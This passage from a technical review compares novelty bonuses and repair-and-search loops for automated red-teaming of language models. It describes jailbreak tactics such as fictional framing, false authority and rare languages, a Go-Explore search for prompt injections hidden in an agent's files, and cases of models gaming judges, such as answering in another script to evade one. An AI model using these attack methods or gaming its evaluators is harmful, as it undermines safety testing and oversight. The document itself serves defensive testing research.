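The measure correctly gives the rewording no reward. But failure 3 is farther than failure 4 from failure 1, so any threshold that separates failures 1 and 4 also separates failures 1 and 3. If failure 5 is about another subject, the measure makes two of the three possible false splits and no false merges.

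Removing the subject from the activations would correct both false splits, but the translation of failure 1 would still count as new. Removing the language as well would fix that, but the rare language is the cause of failure 4, so the measure would then miss the one property that a developer has to repair. A tester can't tell which directions to discard without already knowing what causes the failures.

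Under neuron coverage, the reward for a failure depends on when the attacker finds it. If the attacker finds failure 4 early, its unusual language probably activates many neurons that the archive doesn't yet cover. If the archive already covers nearly all of those neurons, failure 4 earns almost no reward, however different its cause.

RACC, calibrated on plain English requests, would reward failure 3 for its new subject but would probably overlook failure 4. If the target recognizes the request in failure 4, the request should activate much the same directions as failure 1. If the target complied because it didn't recognize the request as harmful, the request may barely activate those directions. This second possibility is plausible because Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks often make a request look less harmful to the model. RACC would therefore tend to make the same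 errors as sorting by topic, with two false splits and two false merges.

It has one clear advantage with failure 5. The request is harmless, so it should activate the safety directions only weakly and receive little reward. An ordinary activation distance would reward the judge's mistake again on every new subject, as a sentence embedding would.

### Keeping only the activations that matter

One possible remedy is to consider only the parts of the network that affect the result. The causal criterion in Ren and colleagues' study comes closest to doing this. It treats the network as a graph of possible links between neurons and measures the share of links for which the test set provides evidence of a causal effect. In decoder-only models, errors increased this share by 0.6 percentage points and noise increased it by 0.1. In the other models, the two increases were closer together.

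However, a causal link from one neuron to another isn't necessarily the cause of a failure, since the links that process grammar are causal too. The method also takes hundreds of times longer than neuron coverage, so Zhou and colleagues ruled it out for large models. Ren and colleagues made it manageable by analysing only three layers.

Another option is to replace neurons with sparse features. A second network learns to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. People can often tell what a feature represents, such as a language or a style of writing. Unlike RACC's directions, the features don't come from a set of harmful prompts, so they could include a rare language or a fictional framing that RACC misses. But counting new features would still reward every new subject. None of the coverage studies above tested sparse features, so the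 value of these features for a novelty bonus is unknown.

A tester could find which features matter for each failure by removing one feature at a time while the target answers and recording how much the attack's success falls. For failures 1, 2 and 3, removing the framing should stop the attack, and removing the subject should make little difference. The same should be true of failure 1 translated into a well-covered language. For failure 4, removing the language should matter most. The novelty bonus would then depend on how much these effects differ between failures, instead of how much the activations differ.

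This would be slow, since testing 64 features ten times each would require 640 answers per failure. The result would also depend on where the tester intervenes, since restoring a shared refusal signal could stop both failure 1 and failure 4. To tell these failures apart, the tester would have to intervene earlier in the network, where the model still represents the framing and the language separately.

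## Bonuses for rarely visited and poorly predicted cases

A novelty bonus needs both a measure of difference and a rule for how fast the bonus shrinks when the attacker keeps returning to the same kind of attack. Researchers who train programs to play video games have worked on this problem for longer than safety testers have. Some of their bonuses shrink as the search revisits a case, and others shrink as a model trained on the search's history gets better at predicting the case.

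### Counting visits

The simplest rule pays for the *n*th visit to a state, meaning everything the program observes at one moment, according to

$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The bonus for the *n*th visit to a case is 1/√*n*, which gives 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average over *n* observations shrinks at the same rate. Some methods use 1/*n*, which falls faster.

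Bonuses based on visit counts don't work when texts almost never repeat. An attacker that chooses among ten words at each of 20 positions can write 10²⁰ different texts, so practically every text it writes is new. Practically all of them therefore earn the full bonus, which no longer distinguishes one text from another.

*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows the same failure in a dungeon game. Each observation in the game includes a time counter that makes it unique, so an established method that counted whole observations failed completely. When the method counted only the player's position, it solved a task called MultiRoom but not one called Freeze. Counting only the game's text messages reversed those results. Someone therefore has to decide which features of a state to count, and a good choice for one task can be useless for another.

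### The elliptical bonus

Embeddings and activations are lists of continuous numbers, so two texts almost never have exactly the same features. The elliptical bonus extends counting to this case by measuring how well the search has already covered each direction in the feature space.

Suppose a tester tries to predict some quantity, such as the harm score, as a weighted sum of an input's features φ. Before any data arrive, the tester treats the weights as independent, each with a variance of 1. This assumption is the identity prior. Each observation, with noise of variance 1, then adds information about the weights in the direction of its own features. After *t* inputs, the matrix Σ holds the accumulated information, and the bonus is the standard deviation of the prediction for a new input *x*:

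$$\Sigma = I + \sum_{j=1}^{t} \phi_j \phi_j^{\top}, \qquad b(x) = \sqrt{\phi(x)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} \phi(x)}$$

The name comes from geometry, since all the feature vectors with the same bonus lie on an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions.

The link to counting appears when the features are one-hot, meaning that each input belongs to one category and its vector has a 1 in that category's position and 0 everywhere else. Each visit to category *k* then adds 1 to the *k*th entry on the diagonal of Σ and changes nothing else. After *N* earlier visits that entry is 1 + *N*, its inverse is 1/(1 + *N*), and

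$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+N}}$$

This is the counting rule again, because the current visit is number *N* + 1. Some methods leave out the square root, which makes the bonus fall faster:

| Earlier visits *N* | With the square root | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The formula also handles partial similarity. Suppose the archive holds 99 copies of one attack, and a new attack has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it. The new attack's feature vector then has a component of 0.8 in the familiar direction and 0.6 in an unfamiliar one, so its bonus is the square root of 0.64/100 + 0.36/1, or about 0.61, almost all of it from the unfamiliar direction.

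This corrects the stagnation that Zhao and colleagues described. Suppose an input is at right angles to 10,000 others and the attacker submits 100 copies of it. The next copy earns about 0.10, regardless of the size of the rest of the archive, compared with 0.99 under average distance.

The attacker also can't get a large bonus by blending old material. If it has visited two unrelated subjects 99 times each, an equal mixture of them gets an elliptical bonus of only 0.1, whereas a nearest-neighbour bonus would reward the mixture's distance from both. But the elliptical bonus would be just as small for an attack that combined two familiar tactics and succeeded where each one alone fails, which would be a false merge.

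### Prediction error as novelty

Random network distillation, or RND, replaces the matrix with neural networks. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describe how it works:

1. The program creates a target network *f* with random weights and never changes it. (This network only supplies numbers to predict, and has nothing to do with the target model under test.)
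2. It creates a second network, the predictor *f̂*.
3. For each input *x* that the search visits, it calculates both outputs and pays the squared difference between them as the bonus.
4. It trains the predictor to reduce that difference.

$$b(x) = \big\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\big\|^2$$

The predictor's error indicates how closely an input resembles its training data, because the predictor can match the random network's arbitrary output only on inputs similar to those it was trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training a predictor mostly on zeros and varying the number of examples of another digit in the training data. The more examples they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of that digit.

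On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart, a program given the bonus scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human. With the bonus, the program often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

The bonus tracks novelty less consistently than a visit count does. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, identify two inconsistencies. Before training, every input is equally new and should earn the same bonus, but some earn more because two random networks happen to disagree more on them. After long training, the remaining errors no longer reflect how often the search visited each input.

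In a simplified example where each visit halves the gap between the networks' outputs, the squared error falls to about a millionth of its starting value after ten visits. It is smaller still after 99 visits, but in practice both errors are zero. A count would still distinguish the two cases, giving a bonus of 0.30 after ten visits and 0.10 after 99.

Yang and colleagues solve this by making the predictor's output depend on the number of visits. On each visit, they train the predictor towards one of several random networks, picked at random. Suppose there are two networks, which output +1 and −1 for some input. After *n* visits, the best prediction is the average of *n* coin flips, each +1 or −1, and the expected square of that average is 1/*n*. The predictor's output can therefore be used to estimate the number of visits, though the estimate is noisy when *n* is small. In their test, this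 version's bonuses were much closer to equal before training and closer to 1/√*n* afterwards.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that ordinary RND detects large changes but barely detects small ones. This is a serious fault for red teaming, where changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous.

### The noisy TV problem

An older type of bonus rewards a program for errors in predicting what will happen next. Suppose a program exploring a building comes across a television showing static. It can never predict the next frame, so its error stays high and it gets the most reward by watching the screen forever.

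Burda and colleagues saw this happen in a version of Montezuma's Revenge that had no television but sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. A program rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation scored 400. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the door.

The same problem can arise in red-teaming. An attacker that earns a bonus whenever a separate model fails to predict the target's reply can ask the target for ten random digits. The chance of predicting them is about one in ten billion, and training doesn't improve it, so the bonus never shrinks even though the replies reveal no weakness.

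RND avoids this problem because its random network always gives the same output for the same input, so each input has a right answer to learn. Another remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error, since static never becomes more predictable. However, Burda and colleagues consider this computationally demanding.

However, RND can still reward a search for producing endless new inputs, such as strings of random letters. Each string is different from the last, and the bonus falls only as far as the predictor can generalize from one string to the next. The bonus would fall quickly if the features represented all gibberish in much the same way, but it would stay high if they responded to individual letters.

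### The whole search or one episode

Visits can accumulate over the whole search, or the count can start again with each episode, which in a game is one attempt and in red teaming might be one conversation. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the options in MultiRoom, where a player has to cross several rooms without touching lava. Reaching the goal earns a reward of about 1. These are average rewards over five runs:

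| Maps used in training | What the bonus counts | Whole search | One episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map each time | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| A new map each time | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Counting features over the whole search helps only if they keep their meaning from one episode to the next. Having visited the top-left corner of one map is no reason to avoid that corner on another, so counting positions this way becomes misleading as the number of maps grows. Counting messages over the whole search does help, because a message such as "It's a wall" means the same on every map.

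A bonus that resets each episode gives the player no extra reason to try something it hasn't done in earlier episodes. Suppose only one of ten corridors leads to a reward, and walking down any of them takes a whole episode. The player gets the same bonus for repeating a corridor as for trying a new one. Similarly, an attacker could open every conversation with the same fictional framing and collect the full bonus each time. The researchers found that multiplying the two kinds of bonus gave more reliable results across different settings than using either alone.

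*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of count to test an AI agent that books flights. The attacker plays a customer and looks for violations of 20 company policies, such as the requirement to ask for confirmation before a booking. Within a conversation, the first violation of a policy earns full credit for its severity, the second earns half, and later ones earn nothing, so three violations of the same policy, each with a severity of 4, earn 4, 2 and 0. A separate bonus is larger for policies that the agent has rarely violated in the search as a whole.

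The best trained attackers exposed violations of 12 of the 20 policies, compared with 7 for a larger model without training. But three easily violated policies still accounted for about 80% of the violations, down from 88%, so counting didn't stop the repetition. The training also differed in too many other ways to show how much of the wider coverage came from the counts.

### Evidence from language models

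Most tests of these bonuses on language models involve mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) applied the elliptical bonus to a model's own activations in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. They averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens, compressed the result to 512 numbers, and left out the square root from the bonus formula.

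In one set of experiments, a model wrote a large pool of answers to each question. The researchers picked answers from the pool one at a time, always taking the one with the highest bonus given those already picked, until they found a correct one. For Qwen2.5 14B, this made checking over 50% more efficient than picking at random on four of five tasks. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, probably because their activations represent the answers less well.

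The method also failed to help when Tuyls and colleagues made the model's output much more random. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel in the activations but were no more likely to be correct.

They then added the bonus to the reward when training Qwen2.5 7B, calculating it for each answer using only the other answers in the same batch. On a set of competition problems, the model trained with the bonus was as likely to solve a problem within 80 attempts as a model trained without it was within 256.

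Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, compared different bonuses within one training method. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.) They train one copy of a model, the explorer, with a novelty bonus. They keep its shortest correct solution to each problem, train a second copy, the student, on those solutions, and then continue the student's training without any bonus. These are the average scores of Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks:

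| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Explorer and student, RND | 48.9 |
| Explorer and student, elliptical bonus | 48.1 |
| Explorer and student, nearest neighbours | 47.4 |
| Ordinary training, no bonus | 45.6 |
| Ordinary training, no bonus, four times as long | 47.3 |
| Ordinary training with RND added | 45.1 |

All three bonuses beat ordinary training of the same length by two to three points, but the bonus may not account for the whole gap, because the model trained without one also had no explorer, no filtering and no second copy.

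The ranking of the bonuses is also uncertain. The best and worst differ by only 1.6 points. RND used activations from three intermediate layers, while the other two bonuses used the final layer. Punjwani and Goldblum had found in early tests that intermediate layers gave a cleaner signal, so the choice of layers may explain why RND came first.

Both studies measure gains in reasoning. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and exploration succeeds once the model finds any route to it. A red team has to find safety failures with different causes, and neither study tests whether the bonuses help with that.

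Two of Punjwani and Goldblum's findings are still useful to red teams. First, giving the bonus for all answers made training unstable and rewarded what they call "novel garbage", so they give it only for correct answers. He et al. multiply novelty by attack success for the same purpose. Second, adding the bonus directly to ordinary training made the text more varied, but it lowered the mathematics score and left the model worse on tests of general ability than it was before training. This would matter less for an attacker model, which, like the explorer, never has to serve users. A tester can push it hard for novelty, keep the failures it finds and discard the model.

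### Few direct uses in red teaming

Published red teaming has rarely used prediction error directly. Hong and colleagues drew on this research for their curiosity-driven attacker but measured novelty by comparing texts. Outside red teaming, *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) steers text generation with a signal like RND's, favouring words for which a small predictor has high error.

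The nearest relative among trained attackers is CALM, to which the *RedTopic* researchers later added their topic bonus. CALM pays for each partly written prompt *s*, after every new token, in inverse proportion to how common such prompts are:

$$b(s) = \frac{1}{\rho(s)\, d(s)}$$

Here ρ is the density of similar partial prompts in the archive, and *d* is their density in the latest attacker's output. Density serves as a count for texts that never recur exactly. An opening that the attacker has used many times gets only a small bonus, even if the prompt ends in a new way.

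In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt CALM and four other attackers in one framework. CALM's density bonus and Hong and colleagues' similarity bonus performed comparably when both used the same sentence encoder. Changing how novelty fades made little difference when the features stayed the same.

Zheng and colleagues also warn against using training bonuses as a final diversity score, because the same attack might receive 1 when the archive is empty and 0.1 at the end of training. They instead recalculate every attack's novelty against the finished archive, leaving out prompts that a classifier labels as gibberish.

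### Go-Explore and the choice of signature

Go-Explore is an algorithm that stores the states it has reached, returns to those it has visited least, and explores from there. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for prompt injections in an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The agent could read files and email, browse the web and run commands. Some of the files contained hidden instructions.

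The algorithm needs a signature, a rule for deciding whether two states are the same. The simple signature records only the names of the tools the agent used. The agent uses no tools when it refuses a request, so refused requests to delete a file, run a command or steal data all produce the same empty signature. The researchers report that 96% of attack intentions fell into one cell with this signature. Their detailed signature adds the tools' arguments and outputs and the last three user messages.

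They ran each signature five times, with different random seeds, and counted alarms from an automatic detector:

| Signature | Alarms in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2, 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| Detailed | 16, 0, 1, 4, 2 | 4.6 |

One run accounts for most of the detailed signature's lead. The alarms are also poor evidence of attacks, since 70% to 90% of them were false. To verify an attack, the researchers required a hidden instruction, a dangerous action immediately after it, and proof that the action succeeded.

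This part of the study can't show whether the simple signature is better than the detailed one, because the runs differed in other ways too. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the simple signature is better because it found all six verified attacks. But those six came from a separate run, with a single seed, more time and a filter against injections switched on. The agent made 411 tool calls in that run, compared with 84 in the run that used the detailed signature and found none.

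The reward experiment has a similar weakness. The search gave 10 points for a new state, 5 for each alarm, 10 for progress towards a secret, 20 for getting past the filter and 100 for a verified attack, with 75 or 150 more for severe ones. When the researchers added the large rewards for verified attacks to a search with the detailed signature, alarms fell from 16 to 1 and tool calls from 84 to 7. They call such rewards harmful, but the 16 alarms came from the one unusually productive seed, and 1 is within the range of the other four seeds. In another single run with the rewards, the search produced 18 alarms and no verified attacks, which suggests that it was collecting points for false alarms.

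A further experiment ran up to 100 searches without the filter. Twenty searches found four types of attack. With 100 searches, the number of verified attacks rose to 54, but there were still only four types.

### Visits, predictions and the five example failures

Suppose the attacker has already found failure 1, the fictional framing about topic X, 99 times. A bonus of 1/√(1 + *N*) then pays the following for the other failures, depending on what it counts:

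| What the bonus counts | Failure 2 | Failure 3 | Failure 4 | Failure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact texts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Topics | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Attack styles, with an entry for rare languages | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row uses the same formula, so each has the same errors as sorting the failures by text, topic or style, assuming that failure 5 has its own topic and style. Leaving out the square root would turn each 0.1 into 0.01 but wouldn't correct any errors, because the features determine which failures count as the same and the formula sets how quickly the bonus shrinks.

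The same applies to prediction error. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (2022) computes the same kind of bonus from images, language and the output of pretrained encoders, and different things count as new in each version. An RND bonus computed from sentence embeddings would also favor new topics. If the bonus is computed from activations, the rare language in failure 4 should produce a large error at first. Once the attacker has written many prompts in that language, another weakness found in it would earn a smaller bonus.

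Failure 5, the judge's mistake, is a particular risk because judges are least reliable on unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a model write up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem and selected the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%, because the reward model gave high scores to strange wrong answers. They then trained a predictor on typical answers and subtracted its prediction error from each score as a penalty, which kept accuracy at 81.1% even with 512 answers.

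A novelty bonus adds the quantity that Yu and colleagues subtract, so it pushes the attacker towards the cases that the judge is most likely to get wrong. Rewarding only successful attacks removes gibberish that does nothing, but not gibberish that the judge mistakes for a harmful answer. The bonus also doesn't shrink much if the features respond to topic and the attacker triggers the same mistake on new subjects.

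Testers could still use the prediction error to catch these mistakes. They could calculate it for the target's responses and send the successes with the highest errors to a second judge or a person before giving the bonus. The attacker would still be rewarded for exploring, and false successes would be less likely to enter the archive.

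## Repairing the target and searching again

All the measures so far require someone to choose whether to compare words, embeddings, labels, tool calls or activations. Testers can avoid that choice by building the repair test into the search. They repair the failures found so far, let the attacker continue against the repaired target, and count any attack that still works as a new failure.

### The loop

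1. The attacker searches for failures of the current target for a fixed number of steps, and the tester stores every input that the judge scores as a failure.
2. The tester retrains the target to refuse the stored inputs.
3. The attacker continues against the repaired target, either from where it left off or from its original state.
4. The tester repeats these steps until the attacker finds very little or the budget runs out.

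The attacker doesn't need a novelty bonus. If *Tₖ* is the target after *k* repairs and *J* is the judge's score, the reward for an input *x* is

$$R_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim T_k(\cdot \mid x)}\left[J(x, y)\right]$$

Each repair lowers this reward for the stored inputs and for any others that the retrained target also refuses.

The attacker in the first section succeeds 60% of the time with role-play and 50% of the time with false claims of authority. After 25 rounds, it writes about 95 role-play inputs for every authority input. If a repair then cuts role-play's success rate to 5%, whatever the wording, each further round multiplies the ratio of authority to role-play inputs by 0.5/0.05, or 10. Authority inputs therefore outnumber role-play inputs after two more rounds.

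Repairing the target and searching again works only if the attacker still occasionally tries the other tactic. If training has reduced that tactic's probability to 1 in 10⁴³, no repair will bring it back. Restarting the attacker solves this but discards what it has learned.

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to leave the target alone and stop rewarding the attacker for failures it has already found. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025), from Korea University, calls this technique Defender. Another of its techniques, Teamplay, trains two attackers together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward, which pushes them towards different prompts. The paper reports that its techniques made existing attackers more effective and more varied.

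Withholding the reward for attacks already found requires a rule for recognizing them. If the rule counts only exact matches and the role-play framing has 100 wordings, blocking ten of them leaves 90 that still succeed 60% of the time, so the attacker has no reason to try false authority. A looser rule would catch the rewordings, but it would need one of the similarity measures from the earlier sections. If the target is repaired instead, which inputs are blocked depends on how it generalizes from its retraining.

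Blocking does have practical advantages. It can't damage the target, and outside testers can use it on a model they aren't able to retrain.

### Active Attacks

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) ran the repair loop on four small models. The attacker wrote short questions, the target replied in at most 30 tokens, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the replies. Training lasted 5,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, they had the target write a refusal to each failure collected so far and trained it on those refusals. They then restarted the attacker and erased its memory of earlier attempts. Finally, they trained one attacker to imitate the successful questions from all the rounds.

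Active Attacks compared its method with five other attackers. Two only imitated existing harmful prompts, one trained on success alone, and one earned a novelty bonus for distance between embeddings, as in Hong and colleagues' method. The fifth, a GFlowNet, was the strongest. Active Attacks used the same GFlowNet training, so comparing these two comes closest to isolating the effect of repairing the target and searching again.

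For this comparison, the researchers trained one copy of each target on 1,024 prompts from the GFlowNet and another on 1,024 prompts from Active Attacks. They then attacked each copy with the other attacker's prompts, which amounts to a repair test on whole collections. These are the average success rates over three runs, in percent:

| Target | Active Attacks against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts | GFlowNet against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts |
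|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.28 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32 | 0.26 |

Yun and colleagues describe the Qwen result as a gain of more than 400 times. That ratio means little, because 0.07% is only about two prompts across all three runs, and the 31.28% has a standard deviation of 26 points between runs. But Active Attacks did better than the GFlowNet on all four models, and its lead over the attacker with the novelty bonus was larger. On average, 49% of Active Attacks' prompts worked against copies trained on the novelty-bonus attacker's prompts, while under 1% of that attacker's prompts worked against copies trained on Active Attacks' prompts. The extra variety somewhat reduced success against the original targets, where Active Attacks' prompts worked 89% of the time and the GFlowNet's 97%.

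This is better evidence than a diversity score, but it has three weaknesses.

The researchers always repaired the target and restarted the attacker together, so the results don't show how much each step contributed. Five fresh attackers might find more failures than one long-running attacker would, even if the target were never repaired.

The attacks were also mostly plain questions without any trick. In the published examples for Qwen, the GFlowNet's prompts are all questions about how to find out where someone lives, while Active Attacks' prompts cover six of the judge's 11 harm categories. The loop may therefore have found mainly topics that the earlier refusal training hadn't covered. If one broader repair would have fixed them all, the loop counted the same weakness several times.

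Finally, some of these failures count as failures only because the judge flags harmless answers. One prompt published as a success asks how doctors treat tetanus, and the target correctly describes the antitoxin. Llama Guard 2's rules list specialized medical advice as a hazard. Training a target to refuse questions about home addresses shouldn't make it refuse this question, so its harmless answer counts as a failure that survived the repair.

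Repairing Qwen added only 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 6%, to a training run of 22 hours and 34 minutes. Repairing a much larger target would take more compute, but the prompts can be reused. Larger models trained on the prompts found with Qwen resisted at least 97% of a mixed set of attacks.

### Repairs that only delay the narrowing

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction*, from November 2026, Tava compared an attacker whose target learned to refuse its successful attacks with one whose target never changed. A third attacker faced an updated target but learned at half the speed. None of them restarted. The table gives the spread of the attacks relative to the untrained attacker, as in Tava's earlier study:

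| | Updated target | Fixed target | Updated target, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread kept at iteration 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Spread kept at iteration 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First iteration with spread below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that worked on the current target, iterations 21–24 | 57–65% | 51–67% | 25–35% |

Updating the target delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but didn't prevent it. By the end, 83% to 88% of the attacks on the updated target began with the same four words.

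Tava also compared each attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed during the first 12 iterations, whether or not the target was changing. An effective repair should shrink this advantage, since it trains the target on those earlier successes. But copying old successes still helped just after an update. The advantage was 14.1 points then and 12.7 points at other times, a difference well within the margin of error.

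The likely explanation is that the repairs were too weak. Each took about 12 training steps on at most 96 examples, a third of them harmless, whereas Yun and colleagues used 200 steps with 1,024 examples per step. From the eighth round on, the updated target favoured refusal more than the original did on every training example that Tava checked, but more than half of the new attacks still worked. Training on the examples had not taught the target to resist the tactic. Tava acknowledges that stronger repairs might give a different result.

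The size of the delay is uncertain too, because Tava ran each condition only once. The runs with updated and fixed targets had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their spread already differed by 0.16 by then. In three earlier runs with an updated target, the attacker kept only 0.70 to 0.76 of its spread at iteration 12, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.50 probably exaggerates the benefit.

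Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also found that training both sides together didn't keep the attacks varied. They switched between training the attacker and training the target every ten steps. Half of the target's training requests were harmless, so it couldn't earn a high reward by refusing everything. These are the success rates of four outside collections of attacks against the target, Qwen2.5 7B, before and after training with their larger attacker:

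| Collection | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| Do Anything Now | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

The last collection contains prompts people wrote to talk a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the repair worked least well against these attacks because the attacker used too few tactics. This explanation is plausible but untested.

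Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the attacker's habits most closely when they trained it against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. The attacker presented nearly every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for randomness in its choice of words raised its diversity scores but lowered its success rate from 84% to 73%, and the attacks still relied on fictional or professional scenarios. They conclude that the reward has to refer to strategies. This is a significant concession, because repairing the target was meant to make such a reward unnecessary.

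OpenAI reports more encouraging results from GPT-Red. As the targets learned to resist one strategy, the attacker's success dipped, and the attacker then moved on to another. Attackers trained against targets that didn't learn were more likely to collapse. Training with only one target also often led to collapse, which OpenAI reduced by using many targets with different strengths. Attacks that an early version found for one of nine fixed models often failed on the others. A varied set of targets can therefore partly replace repeated repairs, since the attacker earns no reward for using a trick on a model that resists it. OpenAI gives no diversity scores for these comparisons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

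### Survivors that aren't new

If the repair teaches the target to refuse only particular phrases, every rewording of the same failure still works and earns the full reward, just as it would under a measure that rewards differences in wording.

In software security, *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that repairs a flaw and then searches for a different way to exploit the same flaw. It treats each success as proof that the repair was incomplete, whereas a count of the attacks that survive the repair would record a new bug. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders* (2026) reports 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed a program's code, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, the change stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around it.

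Testers can check for shallow repairs by leaving some rewordings of each failure out of the training data. If the repair works on the training examples but not on the rewordings left out, testers should strengthen it before continuing the search.

Retraining can also create the failure, because it changes many of the target's weights. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a training loop that collects a fresh set of attacks for every version of the model, partly to catch weaknesses that earlier updates introduced. To tell new weaknesses from older ones, a tester can run each attack that succeeds on the repaired target against the original. If an attack fails on the original, either the repair created the weakness or the attacker adapted the attack's wording to the repaired model. The developer needs to fix any weakness the repair created, but it shouldn't count as a defect of the original.

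Later training can also undo earlier repairs. An attacker that returns to role-play in round five may be exploiting a weakness that the target had stopped showing in round two. Yun and colleagues reduce this risk by including all earlier finds in every repair, and they train the final target on the combined collection. Testers should also rerun the old failures after each repair so that they don't mistake a returning weakness for a new one.

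### Repairs that hide several weaknesses

A repair can also be too broad. After training with the larger attacker, Bullwinkel and colleagues' target complied with 88.8% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which resemble harmful ones, down from 99.2%. A target that has become more cautious in general may resist attacks unrelated to the failures in its training data. The attacker then never finds the weaknesses those attacks would have exposed, and they may return if the developer later retrains the model to refuse less.

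The loop also merges all the failures it finds between two repairs. With Yun and colleagues' settings, the attacker writes 128,000 prompts in each round, and the next repair covers all the failures among them. If these include both role-play and false authority, both may disappear at once, and the results won't show that they needed different fixes. This merging is why the loop needs far fewer repairs than a full cross-repair matrix. To count mechanisms, the tester still has to sort each round's failures and repair separate copies of the target.

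### Errors that repairs can't remove

Repairing the target doesn't correct the judge. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in the reward model, which scores a target's answers during training. It searches for cases where the target gives a harmful answer, cases where the reward model scores a harmful answer higher than a safe one, and cases where both happen. It repairs the reward model before the target, because a flawed reward model would keep rewarding unsafe answers while the target was being trained. *ARES* mainly addresses harmful answers that receive good scores. Failure 5 is the opposite error, but the judge should still be repaired before the target.

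Repairs to a judge can be shallow too. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that repairs written scoring criteria and then attacks them again. In 247 of 293 first-round cases, the attacker found another way to get a bad answer a high score.

The target can also exploit the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their target no reward when it answered an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because it could otherwise have evaded the judge by switching languages. The attack success rate would then have fallen even though the target still gave harmful answers.

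### Repairs and the five example failures

Suppose the attacker finds failure 1 first and the tester repairs it, then finds failure 4 and the tester repairs that too. The figures from the cross-repair matrix give these success rates, assuming that the two repairs don't interfere with each other:

| Stage | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failure 3 | Failure 4 | Failure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original target | 90% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 95% |
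| After repairing failure 1 | 3% | 5% | 12% | 76% | 95% |
| After also repairing failure 4 | 3% | 5% | 12% | 5% | 95% |

After one repair, the rewording in failure 2 and the new topic in failure 3 earn almost nothing, while the rare language in failure 4 earns nearly as much as before. A tester would want these rewards, and none of the earlier measures produced them without a list that already included rare languages. This result is partly circular, because the repair test also defines the right answer. It also depends on how broad the repair is. A repair that covers only the wording of failure 1 produces all three possible false splits, and one that makes the target more cautious in every language produces three false merges.

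Failure 5 causes a problem even in this favourable example. It has the highest success rate from the start, so an attacker that follows the reward will probably find it first. If the judge makes the same mistake on 20 subjects, the loop can record 20 new failures and train the target to refuse 20 kinds of reasonable question, while failures 1 to 4 remain unrepaired.

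## What happens when the measures are compared with one another

Nearly every method described so far comes with figures that make its attacks look more varied than those of its rivals. Many of these figures are circular, because the researchers scored the finished attacks by the same kind of difference that they had told the search to look for:

| Study | Difference sought in the search | Difference scored afterwards | Other evidence |
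|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Wording, embeddings | Wording, embeddings | Success rate |
| Lee and Lee | Wording, embeddings | Wording | Toxicity of the replies |
| Zhao and colleagues | Embeddings | Wording, embeddings from the same encoder | Retraining, then attacks from outside collections |
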